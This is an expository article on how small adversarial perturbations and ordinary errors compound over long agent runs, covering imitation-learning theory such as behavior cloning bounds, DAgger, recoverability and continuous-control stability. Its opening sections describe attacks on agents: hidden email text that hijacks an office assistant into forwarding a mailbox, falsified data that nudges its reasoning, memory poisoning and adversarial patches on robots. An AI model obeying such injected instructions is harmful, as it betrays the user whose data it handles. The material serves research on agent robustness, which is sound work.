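# How small adversarial perturbations grow over long agent runs

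## Agents, perturbations and the ways an error can grow

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a robot arm and a language model that reads email and operates software on someone's behalf. Because each observation depends partly on the agent's earlier actions, an error at one step can change the situations it meets later. An attacker can exploit this by introducing a small disturbance that the agent's own actions then enlarge. The disturbance dies out within a few steps in some systems but ruins the run in others.

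Since at least 2011, imitation-learning theory has described how an agent's own mistakes accumulate. That theory covers unintended mistakes. It is not obvious that the same analysis applies when an attacker chooses the mistake and often its timing.

### The loop

Suppose a wheeled robot must reach a target in a building without hitting anything. At each step it receives a camera image and moves forward or turns, and the next image shows the view from where it ends up. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that chooses an action based on what the robot has observed. A *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of observations and actions from the start of the task to its end, and the *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in it.

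A language-model agent has the same structure, with text in place of images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, describes such an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, turns the output into an action such as a function call, and puts the result into the next prompt. Suppose an office assistant of this kind has to check a month's invoices and pay the correct ones. Its observations are emails and spreadsheet rows, and its actions are searches, calculations and payments. Unlike the robot, it usually keeps old tool results in the prompt, so the model reads them again at every later step.

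The simplest way to train a policy from an expert is *behavior cloning*. For example, someone drives a robot by keyboard, a computer stores each image with the key pressed, and a model learns to predict the key from the image. Training treats these pairs as unrelated, but in use, each action affects what the agent sees next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of an agent that slightly misjudges a turn and enters a dead end that the expert never visited. The training data contain nothing about the dead end, so the agent's next action is likely to be wrong too, and to take it further from the situations it trained on. *Distribution shift* (Santana's term is covariate shift) is the gap between those situations and the ones the agent's own actions lead it into. Even without an attacker, a noisy sensor or a clumsy demonstrator is enough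 to start this process.

### Where and when an attacker can act

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change that an attacker makes to an agent's observations, actions or context in order to cause harm. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to apply such changes at run time to policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. In one of their examples, from the video game Pong, the change is so small that it disappears when the image is rounded to eight bits per pixel, but the policy reads the unrounded image, misses the ball and loses the point.

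Whether a perturbation is small depends on how it is measured, and Huang and colleagues tried more than one measure. Capping the change to each pixel produced the invisible perturbation. When they capped the total change instead, the best attack altered a few pixels heavily and drew a fake ball below the real one. Text has no comparable measure. Changing one digit in an invoice is a tiny edit by character count but may change the meaning enormously, so researchers who attack language-model agents have to define smallness some other way.

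Most published attacks on reinforcement-learning agents alter what the agent observes, according to the survey in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An attacker can also alter the action after the policy has chosen it, for example by making a robot turn a few degrees further than commanded, or alter how the environment responds to the action. (Attacks on training data or rewards change the policy itself and raise different questions.) *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the fair objection that tampering with observations requires access to the input stream before the agent acts, which is impractical in many real applications.

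The objection is much weaker for the office assistant, which reads emails and web pages written by strangers. An attacker only has to write one of them, so tool results are the natural route for an attack. Memory is another route. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on language-model agents, describes how a poisoned record can sit unused in an agent's long-term memory and return as trusted context in a later session.

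The timing of a perturbation matters as much as its entry point. An *attacked step* is a step at which the perturbation is present. An attacker may perturb a single step, several chosen steps or the whole run. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on every frame, on only the first or second half of the run, and on every *n*th frame, using agents that control simulated robots and other bodies from camera images. A single attacked step is the cleanest test of growth, because everything that goes wrong afterwards comes from the loop itself. An attack on every step usually does the most damage, but it is the least useful for learning how the damage arose.

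*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It studies robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. With an adversarial patch in view for the whole run, success on LIBERO-Long, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, fell from 91% to 9%. That drop fits equally well with one early error that throws the robot off course or a fresh error at every step while the patch is visible. To separate the two explanations, the study removed the patch partway through and compared each attacked run with a clean run that had the same task, starting state and random seed. It found that the harm continued after the patch was removed.

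The number of attacked steps is hard to define for a language-model agent, because a perturbation introduced once can stay in the prompt. If a doctored email arrives at step 10 of 50, the attacker has acted only once, but the email stays in the prompt for the remaining 40 steps unless something removes it.

### Nudges and hijacks

A malicious email can attack the office assistant by giving it false information or by giving it instructions. In one example, an email quotes a false exchange rate, so the assistant converts an invoice wrongly, finds that the total no longer matches, and looks for a discrepancy that does not exist. In another, hidden text in the email tells the assistant to forward the mailbox to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

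The false exchange rate is a *nudge*. It gives no orders, and it does most of its harm through later steps. Xu and colleagues treat this as manipulation of evidence, in which the agent still plans sensibly, but from fabricated facts. The hidden text is an instruction, and it works because a language model receives orders and data in one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues call the result hijacking, meaning that the agent performs the attacker's task instead of the user's, or alongside it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from the software-security foundation OWASP, also lists goal hijacking, memory poisoning and cascading failures separately.

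The effect of a nudge depends on how it grows over the run, but a hijack can often do its damage without any growth. If an agent forwards a user's mailbox to an attacker, the mail is gone whether the run lasts five steps or five hundred. The usual score for hijacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It doesn't measure whether small errors grow. The line between nudges and hijacks is blurred in some cases. Vassilev and colleagues mention injections in stages, where the first instruction only sends the model to a page that holds further instructions.

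### A one-line model of growth

Most of the possible growth patterns appear in a system with a single number:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + nudge

Here x is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, and a is the factor by which the loop multiplies the existing distance at each step. The table uses nudges of 0.01.

| a | One nudge, fifty steps later | Displacement after fifty nudges, one per step | Running total of displacement over those fifty steps |
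|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 12.75 |
| 1.1 | 1.17 | 11.6 | 123 |

At a = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the displacement. The effect of a single nudge almost disappears. Under an attack at every step, the displacement levels off near 0.1, where the correction cancels each new nudge. Two runs that start slightly apart draw together, a property control theorists call *incremental stability*.

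At a = 1 the displacement neither shrinks nor grows on its own, so a single nudge of 0.01 leaves a displacement of 0.01 indefinitely. With a nudge at every step, the displacement grows in proportion to time, and its running total grows with the square of time. Doubling the run from 50 to 100 steps doubles the displacement to 1 and roughly quadruples the total, to 50.5. The best-known worst-case bound for behavior cloning also grows with the square of the horizon.

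At a = 1.1 growth is exponential. The single nudge that has become 1.17 after fifty steps would be about 138 after a hundred.

*Compounding* means that total damage grows beyond the sum of the errors made at each step taken alone. The fifty nudges sum to 0.5. At a = 1 the final displacement is also exactly 0.5, so the error has not compounded by that measure, but the running total is about 25 times as large, and that ratio keeps rising as the run gets longer. At a = 0.9 the running total also exceeds the sum of the nudges, but never by more than a factor of ten, however long the run. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that adversarial perturbations compound along trajectories in reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning. That claim is too general, because some loops compound errors and others absorb them.

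The same model illustrates how an adversary changes the outcome. Suppose a = 1 and the fifty nudges are accidental, each as likely to push left as right. They mostly cancel, and the typical final displacement is about 0.07. An attacker who always pushes left produces a displacement of 0.5 with nudges of the same size. An attacker limited to one nudge produces the largest final displacement by applying it at the last step if a is 0.9 and at the first step if a is 1.1.

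In real agents, the factor a changes from one situation to the next, and an attacker can look for situations in which it is large. Displacement also has limits, since a robot that has fallen over cannot fall further. For the office assistant, it is not clear what x would represent.

### Why the measure matters

Researchers score runs in two main ways, and the choice can decide whether they see growth at all. One is summed cost, which adds up the damage at every step and can keep rising until the run ends. The other is pass or fail at the end, which counts at most one failure per run. A robot stuck in a dead end for 400 steps has ten times the summed cost of a robot stuck for 40, but each counts as one failure. A bound that grows with the square of the horizon therefore applies to summed cost, since a failure rate cannot exceed 100%.

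Failure rates can also overstate how much errors grow, because they rise with the horizon even when errors have no effect on one another. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step fails in about 39% of fifty-step runs and 87% of two-hundred-step runs, only because the longer runs have more steps at which it can fail. Xu and colleagues cite falling success on longer tasks in their discussion of error amplification, but that fall alone does not establish amplification.

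In *ARB4WM*, attacks on the first half of a run generally did more harm than attacks on the second half, across four control tasks scored by summed reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the agent's internal memory, and they describe the damage from attacking every frame as a compounding process. The difference suggests that errors outlast the attack, but they may not grow, since an early error that persists at the same size has more steps in which to lower the total reward.

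The reported scores allow a rough check of whether the damage compounds. Under one type of attack, the standard agent scored 0.748 with the first half attacked, 0.802 with the second half attacked and 0.585 with every frame attacked. If its score under the sparsest attack, 0.963, is used as a stand-in for an undisturbed run, the drops from attacking each half separately add up to 0.38, the same as the drop from attacking every frame. The damage from the two halves was therefore roughly additive, though errors may still have compounded within each half.

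Other measures keep some of the information that a final verdict loses. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the average error along a predicted driving path with the error at its end, and finds that attacks raise the end error more because the deviation typically increases along the path. The ratio of end error to average error depends on how the deviation grows. It is one if the deviation is constant, about two if it grows linearly from zero, and more than four for a single nudge at a = 1.1 over fifty steps. These are predicted paths, though, so the errors can't affect later observations unless a car acts on the predictions.

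*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) measures how long each language-model agent stays safe before its first failure as it moves through a simulated New York, because a minor early deviation can create a vulnerability several turns later. Tests of repair need a separate measure, the *recovery rate*, which is the share of disturbed runs that still succeed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can bound the worst-case damage for every system that meets its assumptions, or show that no bound below a certain size is possible. It does not show how often the worst case occurs, and a language-model agent may not meet the assumptions.

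Controlled experiments can show cause if each attacked run is paired with a matching clean run and the attack stops early enough to observe its aftermath. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, the clean run recovered in every paired episode, which rules out the explanation that the attacked robots simply ran out of steps. The results of such experiments apply only to the agents, tasks and attacks tested, and a better attack might succeed where a tested one failed.

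Records of ordinary runs cover realistic tasks at lengths that few experimenters can reproduce, and researchers can use them to check whether one error tends to follow another. However, these runs involve no attacker. Hard tasks also tend to be both long and error-prone, so longer runs may fail more often even if one error doesn't cause the next.

Trials of recovery mechanisms measure how much damage a repair removes, which depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the repair. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, compressing and smoothing the camera images before they reached the agent restored part of the lost performance, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for this processing.

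## Proofs for discrete decisions: the quadratic bound and its limits

The best-known proofs about accumulating mistakes treat each decision as right or wrong. The agent picks from a list of actions, such as forward, left and right, and makes a mistake whenever its choice differs from the expert's. Such a mistake has no size for later steps to multiply, and the harm it does can't exceed the value of the rest of the run. This rules out the exponential growth possible in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as steering angles. Damage can still grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the run. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of that form for behavior cloning.

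### One mistake and the steps after it

Suppose a wheeled robot trained by behavior cloning picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of situations taken from the expert's own runs. Until its first mistake, it stays in situations like those, so its error rate remains ε. After that, it may end up somewhere the expert never went, where nothing in its training limits how often it errs. In the worst case, it never recovers and fails at every step from the first mistake onward.

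Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the argument as a short calculation. To make its first mistake at step t, the robot has to get t−1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). It then loses step t and everything after it, H−t+1 steps in all. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible t gives the expected loss:

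Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + (H−2)ε(1−ε)² + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1)

When Hε is small, the powers of (1−ε) are all close to one, so the sum is roughly ε(H + (H−1) + … + 1), or about εH²/2. It grows with the square of H because a longer run has both more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more remaining steps that can go wrong after it.

The table uses ε = 0.001, or one wrong action in a thousand.

| Horizon H | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step (εH) | Expected steps lost if the robot never returns | Approximation εH²/2 | Chance of at least one mistake |
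|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 50,000 | over 99.9% |

At 100 steps the approximation is nearly exact, and the robot loses about 49 times as much as it would if each mistake cost a single step. At 1,000 steps the approximation is more than a third too high, because it counts new mistakes after the robot is already lost. At 10,000 steps it gives a loss five times the length of the run, which is impossible. Almost every run of that length goes wrong, on average after about 1,000 steps, and the robot loses nearly all the remaining steps.

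This levelling-off is called saturation. Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the loss by 3.9, close to the factor of four that quadratic growth implies. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the loss by only 3.1, and for much longer runs the factor approaches two. An experiment can therefore detect quadratic growth only in runs much shorter than 1/ε, most of which contain no mistakes.

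The calculation assumes the same error rate at every step, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also covers rates that vary, with ε₁ at the first step, ε₂ at the second and so on. The loss over H steps is then at most Hε₁ + (H−1)ε₂ + … + ε_H, so early mistakes add the most to it. Over 100 steps with an average rate of 0.001, the rates add up to 0.1. If they are equal, the loss is about 5 steps. If the robot errs only at the first step, with probability 0.1, it loses 10 steps on average. If it errs only at the last step, with the same probability, it loses 0.1. For any such arrangement with average rate ε, the loss is at most εH², capped at H. In this example that bound is 10 steps, about twice the loss when the rates are equal.

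### A task on which the bound is tight

A learned policy can lose nearly as much as the quadratic bound allows. Janson's Harvard lecture *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024) gives an example with a starting state, a good state that gives one point per step, and a bad state that gives none. The expert moves from the start to the good state and stays there, collecting H−1 points. The learned policy behaves perfectly in the good state, but at the start it moves to the bad state with probability Hε. There it always picks the wrong action and stays.

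On the expert's states, this policy errs at only one of the H steps, with probability Hε, so its average error rate is ε. Its behavior in the bad state doesn't count towards that average, because the expert never goes there. The policy has a probability Hε of losing all H−1 points, so its expected loss is εH(H−1). With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, it has a 10% chance of losing 99 points, which is an average loss of 9.9, just under the bound of 10.

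Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an older example by Kääriäinen, from 2006, about a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Given the correct previous item, the model errs at rate ε. Given its own previous output, it makes this many mistakes on average over H items:

H/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

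The formula describes a yes-or-no sequence in which one mistake inverts every later answer until another mistake inverts them back. For ε = 0.001, it gives 4.7 wrong answers in 100 items and 284 in 1,000. Because later mistakes can undo earlier ones, the share of wrong answers levels off at a half instead of approaching one. In short sequences, these corrections are too rare to matter, and the number of wrong answers again grows quadratically.

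### Total reward, and agents scored pass or fail

The general proof, which Janson's lecture also contains, needs no assumption about what happens after a mistake. It compares two runs. In the first, the expert controls the robot for the first k steps and the learned policy controls it for the rest. In the second, the policy takes over one step earlier. The two runs can differ only if the expert and the policy choose different actions at step k. If they do, the runs' scores differ by at most R, the gap between the best and worst possible total reward for a whole run.

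Moving the handover from the end of the run to its start, one step at a time, turns the expert's run into the policy's run. The handover passes Hε disagreements on average, and each adds at most R to the loss. The average total loss is therefore at most R·H·ε.

The bound is H²ε if the robot can earn up to one point per step, since R then equals H, but only Hε if the score is pass or fail, since R is then 1. The office assistant either pays the right invoices or does not, so the theory predicts that its failure rate rises in proportion to the length of the task until it saturates. With ε = 0.001, the mistakes can add at most 10 percentage points of failures at 100 steps. In the never-returns case, they add 9.5 points at 100 steps and 63 at 1,000, as in the last column of the table.

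On a pass-or-fail scale, the proof of the quadratic bound predicts a failure rate that rises in a straight line, so seeing such a rise does not refute the bound.

### Recoverability and DAgger

Drivers who drift towards the edge of a lane usually steer back and lose very little. The *recoverability parameter* μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues introduced it as u, and later papers write it as μ. In a task where the expert needs at most five steps to get back on course and each step is worth one point, μ is about 5, however long the run.

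They then proved a second bound by reversing the handovers, so that the learned policy controls the first k steps and the expert finishes the run. Letting the policy act for one more step changes the score only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and the change is at most μ because the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Summing over all H steps gives a loss of at most μHε. For μ = 5, ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 5 lost steps, compared with 368 in the table.

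In the R·H·ε bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in the μHε bound it is the error rate on the states the learned policy reaches, including unusual ones that result from its own mistakes. Ordinary behavior cloning does not control the second rate, because its training data may not include those unusual states.

Ross and colleagues designed the training method *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation) to control it. The first round is plain behavior cloning. In each later round, the current policy runs, the expert records what it would have done in every state the policy visited, and a new policy trains on all the data collected so far. The method returns the policy that performs best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, because a poor policy would otherwise reach states that a better one will never visit.

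Suppose that in Janson's example the correct action in the bad state leads straight back to the good one. A wrong first move then loses only one point if the expert takes over, so μ is 1. Behavior cloning can still lose εH(H−1), because no demonstration includes the bad state. With DAgger, once a policy reaches the bad state, the expert supplies the correct action as training data, and the next policy can leave after one step.

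The guarantee, in its simplest form, assumes unlimited data in each round. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, at least one policy in the series loses no more than μHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states visited during training. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. (Researchers have since adapted it to language-model agents.)

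A practical drawback of the method is that an expert has to label the situations that the machine's own actions led to. Its theoretical guarantee is also weak when μ is large. If a wrong action is irreversible, even a perfect expert can't repair the damage, and μ may be as large as H, which makes the μHε bound no better than H²ε. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that for μ to stay small, the expert must be able to return within a few steps to roughly the states it would have been in anyway.

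Because μ is a maximum over all states and actions, one irreversible action is enough to make it large for the whole task. If the office assistant runs a wrong search, it only has to search again. A payment to the wrong account may make the task fail, and that payment alone then determines μ. When the task is scored pass or fail, μ cannot exceed 1 and can be read as the largest drop in the chance of success from one wrong action, assuming an expert acts from then on. If an expert could still save the task at least 95% of the time after any single mistake, μ would be at most 0.05. If the task also allowed one payment that nobody could recover, μ could rise to 1.

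### When no learner can avoid quadratic loss

The example with the bad state shows that a policy with error rate ε can lose about εH², but it doesn't show that a learner would end up with such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound is tight, behavior cloning loses nothing after a single demonstration. They therefore asked how well the best possible learner can do with N demonstrations of a task with |S| states.

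Their answer is a loss of about |S|H²/N in the worst case, capped at H. To prove that no method does better, they built a task with one bad state, which gives no reward and has no exit. In every other state, the expert's action earns reward and leads to a new, randomly drawn state, while any other action may lead to the bad state. The N demonstrations will miss some states, and in those the learner can only guess. It guesses wrong with probability of order |S|/N per step, and each wrong guess can lose the reward for the rest of the run.

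Asking the expert for help during training does not change this result. A learner that leaves the expert's path lands in the terrible state, where it has nothing useful to ask. It therefore learns most by following the expert throughout, which gives it data no better than ordinary demonstrations. Behavior cloning already achieves the |S|H²/N rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case. At this rate, a learner needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss constant when the horizon doubles.

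Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps, because a learner with an exact model of it can work out how to correct itself in states that no demonstration covers. For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues gave a method whose loss grows as |S|H^1.5/N.

The terrible state is rather artificial, since it also traps the expert. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) removes it by requiring that μ be small. A learner that can query the expert while it acts then achieves a loss of about μ|S|H/N, which is linear in the horizon. A learner that only has recorded demonstrations still faces |S|H²/N in the worst case, even if μ is as small as 1. This is the clearest theoretical case for training on recoveries, because the possibility of recovery does little to help an agent that has never seen one demonstrated.

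### How often the worst case applies

Practitioners have long reported that plain behavior cloning often works well, even though the theory's main result is that errors can grow quadratically. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, explain the discrepancy by dividing tasks into three regimes.

In the easy regime, the learner can copy the expert exactly, a condition called *realizability*. Enough data then drives ε towards zero, and the compounded loss also approaches zero. In the hard regime, the learner cannot copy the expert exactly and can reach states the expert never visits. Loss of order H²ε is then unavoidable without further access to the expert.

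Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these two the Goldilocks regime. Exact copying is still impossible, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits, if only rarely. If the learner is at most C times as likely as the expert to be in any given state, the loss from behavior cloning is at most the smaller of CμHε and H²ε. With C = 10 and μ = 5, the linear bound is smaller for runs longer than 50 steps. At 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, it limits the loss to 50 steps, while the quadratic bound allows a loss of all 1,000. They argue that a learner with a simulator and the original demonstrations can correct for the remaining mismatch without asking the expert again.

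A self-driving car that receives its own previous action as an input can compound its mistakes. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the previous action predicts the next one well in the training data, and the model learns to rely on it. When the model is driving, one mistaken touch of the brake makes it more likely to brake at the next step, and then at the one after. The error rate on recorded data doesn't reveal this problem, because the previous action in that data is always the expert's.

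Spencer and colleagues also tested plain behavior cloning on the benchmarks used in recent imitation-learning papers, and it did very well. They concluded that all of these benchmarks belong to the easy regime. A method tested only on such tasks can therefore seem to stop errors from compounding when they would not have compounded anyway. They also suggest, explicitly as speculation, that many real applications fall in the Goldilocks regime.

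### Learning that does not get worse with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behavior cloning with the *log loss*, a training score that penalizes a model more when it gives less probability to the expert's actual action. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given performance doesn't depend on the horizon.

For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss is at most of order R·log|Π|/N, where N is again the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear in this bound. With a billion candidate policies, log|Π| is about 21, so 1,000 demonstrations give a bound of about 2% of R, apart from a constant factor.

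The result is consistent with R·H·ε because ε can shrink as demonstrations get longer. Doubling the length of each demonstration doubles the number of examples of the expert's choices. When the same rule produces all those choices, the extra examples help the learner identify it, and ε falls by about half. The product Hε, which limits the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, therefore stays about the same. The older analysis held ε fixed while H grew, which is reasonable for a finished policy with a measured error rate but leaves out the extra information in longer demonstrations.

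The result depends on three assumptions. First, the expert's policy must be one of the candidates, a condition called realizability. Second, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, so that log|Π| doesn't grow with the horizon. In the worst-case tasks of Rajaraman and colleagues, the expert may follow a separate rule in every state at every time step, which makes log|Π| proportional to |S|H and the loss quadratic again. Third, total reward must stay within a fixed range as tasks get longer. If each step can add up to one point, R equals H and the loss grows linearly, which many researchers had thought achievable only with an expert available to query.

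Rajaraman and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that sharing parameters helps in a narrower setting. When experts choose actions by a linear formula, using one formula throughout the run reduces the growth of the loss from quadratic to linear.

Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They trained expert policies, then cloned them while varying the number of demonstrations and the length of the runs. With reward normalized, the clones did not fall further behind their experts as the runs got longer. Given what Spencer and colleagues found about standard benchmarks, the results are good evidence that the theory describes realizable tasks correctly, but weaker evidence about how common such tasks are.

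Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail. For example, a human driver checks mirrors that the camera doesn't show, so a policy that sees only the camera image can't reproduce choices that depend on them. This situation is usually called *misspecification*, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies how to make interactive training more efficient when it occurs.

The log loss is also the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns from pairs of prompts and good answers. But *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* cautions that the horizon-free guarantee is meaningful in this setting only if log|Π| is small and the demonstrator belongs to the set of candidates, which amounts to strong assumptions about exactly how the demonstrator writes.

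### Errors that nobody chooses

Every ε in these proofs is an average, taken over the expert's states for behavior cloning and over the states the learner reaches in its own runs for DAgger. The log-loss result limits how often a policy departs from the expert in ordinary runs. In all three cases, the task and the policies determine how often each state occurs, and no adversary selects states for the harm they will do.

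Policies with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to an adversary. One robot might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing wrongly in every situation. Another might choose correctly except when a fire extinguisher stands at the left edge of the image, which happens in one situation in a thousand, and then it always turns into the wall. Both have ε = 0.001, so over 100 steps the bound on their average loss is the same, 10 steps. But an adversary who can place a fire extinguisher at the left edge of the image at the first step can make the second robot err with certainty, and if the robot never recovers, it loses all 100 steps.

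The limit on the harm from each mistake holds up better under attack than the limit on the number of mistakes. μ covers every wrong action in every state, so it also covers the one an attacker would pick, provided that something as capable as the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

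## Proofs for continuous control: when errors shrink and when they grow exponentially

A robot that chooses steering angles or forces almost never reproduces its expert's action exactly. In the discrete theory, a learned policy that steers by 12.41 degrees when the expert steers by 12.40 has made a mistake, and it will probably make another at every later step. The error rate ε is then 1, so the bound H²ε equals H², which is useless because the loss can't exceed H.

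Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) made this precise in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* by considering a learner that sees n exact examples of a function whose output changes no faster than its input. The learner can get within about 1/n of the correct output, but in the worst case it has no chance of matching it exactly. The horizon-free guarantee that Foster, Block and Misra proved for the log loss fails because it also relies on the learner matching the expert most of the time.

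The theory therefore has to use the distance between two actions instead of a count of mistakes. The loss per step still has an upper limit, so exponential growth eventually stops, but a tiny error may have ruined the run by then.

Many robot models round each action to the nearest entry in a fixed list. This makes exact matches possible again but adds a rounding error at every step. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the resulting harm grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth. Without stability, rounding errors can grow exponentially, like any other errors.

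### The stability condition

The full name of the condition is *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. It compares two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, and requires that at every step t

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C·ρ^(t−1)·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k = 1, …, t−1. The double bars measure distance, C is at least 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1.

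The left side is the gap between the two runs at step t. The first term on the right is what remains of the gap they started with, which shrinks by the factor ρ at each step. The sum adds the effects of every difference in action since then. A difference at step k has had t−1−k steps to fade, so recent differences count most. The constant C allows a gap to widen for a while before it shrinks.

Suppose C = 2 and ρ = 0.9. A single nudge of 0.01 to the action can create a gap of at most 0.02, which shrinks to at most 0.007 ten steps later. If nudges of this size continue at every step, the gap can never exceed C/(1−ρ) = 20 times their size, or 0.2. The one-number model with a = 0.9 is the case where ρ = 0.9 and C = 1.

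A system can meet this condition in open loop or in closed loop. It is stable in *open loop* if two runs draw together when both receive the same fixed list of commands. Many robot arms come close to this, because motors with their own fast controllers pull the arm towards each commanded position. A system is stable in *closed loop* if the runs draw together when a policy observes the system and adjusts the commands. A broom balanced on a palm is unstable in open loop, but a skilled person can make the closed loop stable.

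Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the learner's own closed loop is stable, its loss is at most C(2+L)/(1−ρ) times its total error on the expert's runs, where L limits how fast the learned policy's action changes with the state. For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the multiplier is 60 for runs of any length. But a learner that doesn't know how the system responds to its actions can't check that its own loop is stable, and the stability of the expert's loop doesn't guarantee it.

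### Two systems that look the same in the data

Simchowitz and colleagues prove their main theorem for policies they call simple. A simple policy's average action depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any random noise in the action has the same distribution in every state. Smooth deterministic policies qualify. The theorem shows that there are tasks with smooth experts, stable in both open and closed loop, on which any method that returns a simple policy can suffer a loss of at least a constant times 1.05^H times the achievable training error, up to a cap, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. More demonstrations reduce the achievable training error but don't change this factor.

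The proof builds two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates, which can be thought of as progress along a path and sideways drift. In the demonstrations used to study movement along the path, drift is always zero, and the two systems and their experts behave identically. The systems differ only in how drift develops and how their experts would correct it, and no demonstration shows either.

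The table gives the factor that multiplies the drift at each step, calculated from their matrices with the one free parameter set to 1/8.

| Correction for drift | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A's | 0 | −2.09 |
| Expert B's | 2.09 | 0 |
| Best single compromise | 1.05 | −1.05 |

Each expert removes the drift in its own system in one step, but would more than double it in the other. A smooth policy responds to small drifts in roughly fixed proportion, and no proportion prevents the drift from growing in both systems. Each step multiplies the drift by one factor in the first system and another in the second. These factors always differ by about 2.09, so at least one must have an absolute value of about 1.05 or more. Even a policy that compromises between the two experts multiplies the drift by almost 100 over 100 steps.

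A policy that did nothing would be stable in both systems, but in system A only because movement along the path corrects the drift. The expert's normal actions cancel that correction, so a learner that copies them well cancels it too.

The proof starts the drift by adding an opening move that follows a complicated curve, which the learner gets slightly wrong. The expert executes this move perfectly and never drifts, so its demonstrations contain no corrections.

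In simulations of this construction, plain behavior cloning performed worse in rollouts as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the stable system damped their effects. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than plain cloning.

More complicated policies can avoid this exponential growth. A policy could, for example, apply expert A's correction on odd steps and expert B's on even steps. The wrong correction roughly doubles the drift, but the right one then removes it. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe policies that choose the correction at random or learn from the system's response. These policies work on this particular construction, but how far they extend to other systems is an open question.

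### Unstable systems and spread-out data

If the system is unstable in open loop, no such trick is enough. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for every method that learns only from expert runs, there are tasks on which the loss is at least a constant times 2^H times the achievable training error, again up to a cap. The method may use memory, randomness or abrupt changes of action. Doubling at every step turns an error of one in a million into an error of about one in 20 steps. The expert's closed loop is stable throughout, so the difficulty comes from what its runs fail to show. (The construction needs more state dimensions for longer runs, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.)

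Better data can prevent exponential error growth. If the expert's states at each step after the first are sufficiently spread out, with a smooth probability density and few gaps, the loss of plain behavior cloning grows at most linearly with the horizon for a given total training error, apart from a small term for poorly covered states. This guarantee requires smooth policies, a training error that is already small, and an expert that keeps the system stable, though the system may be unstable on its own. Random variation in the expert's actions can produce this spread if the actions can push the state in every direction.

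### Action chunking

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that two common practices in robotics avoid exponential growth in errors. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot executes them without using new observations. It suits systems that are stable in open loop.

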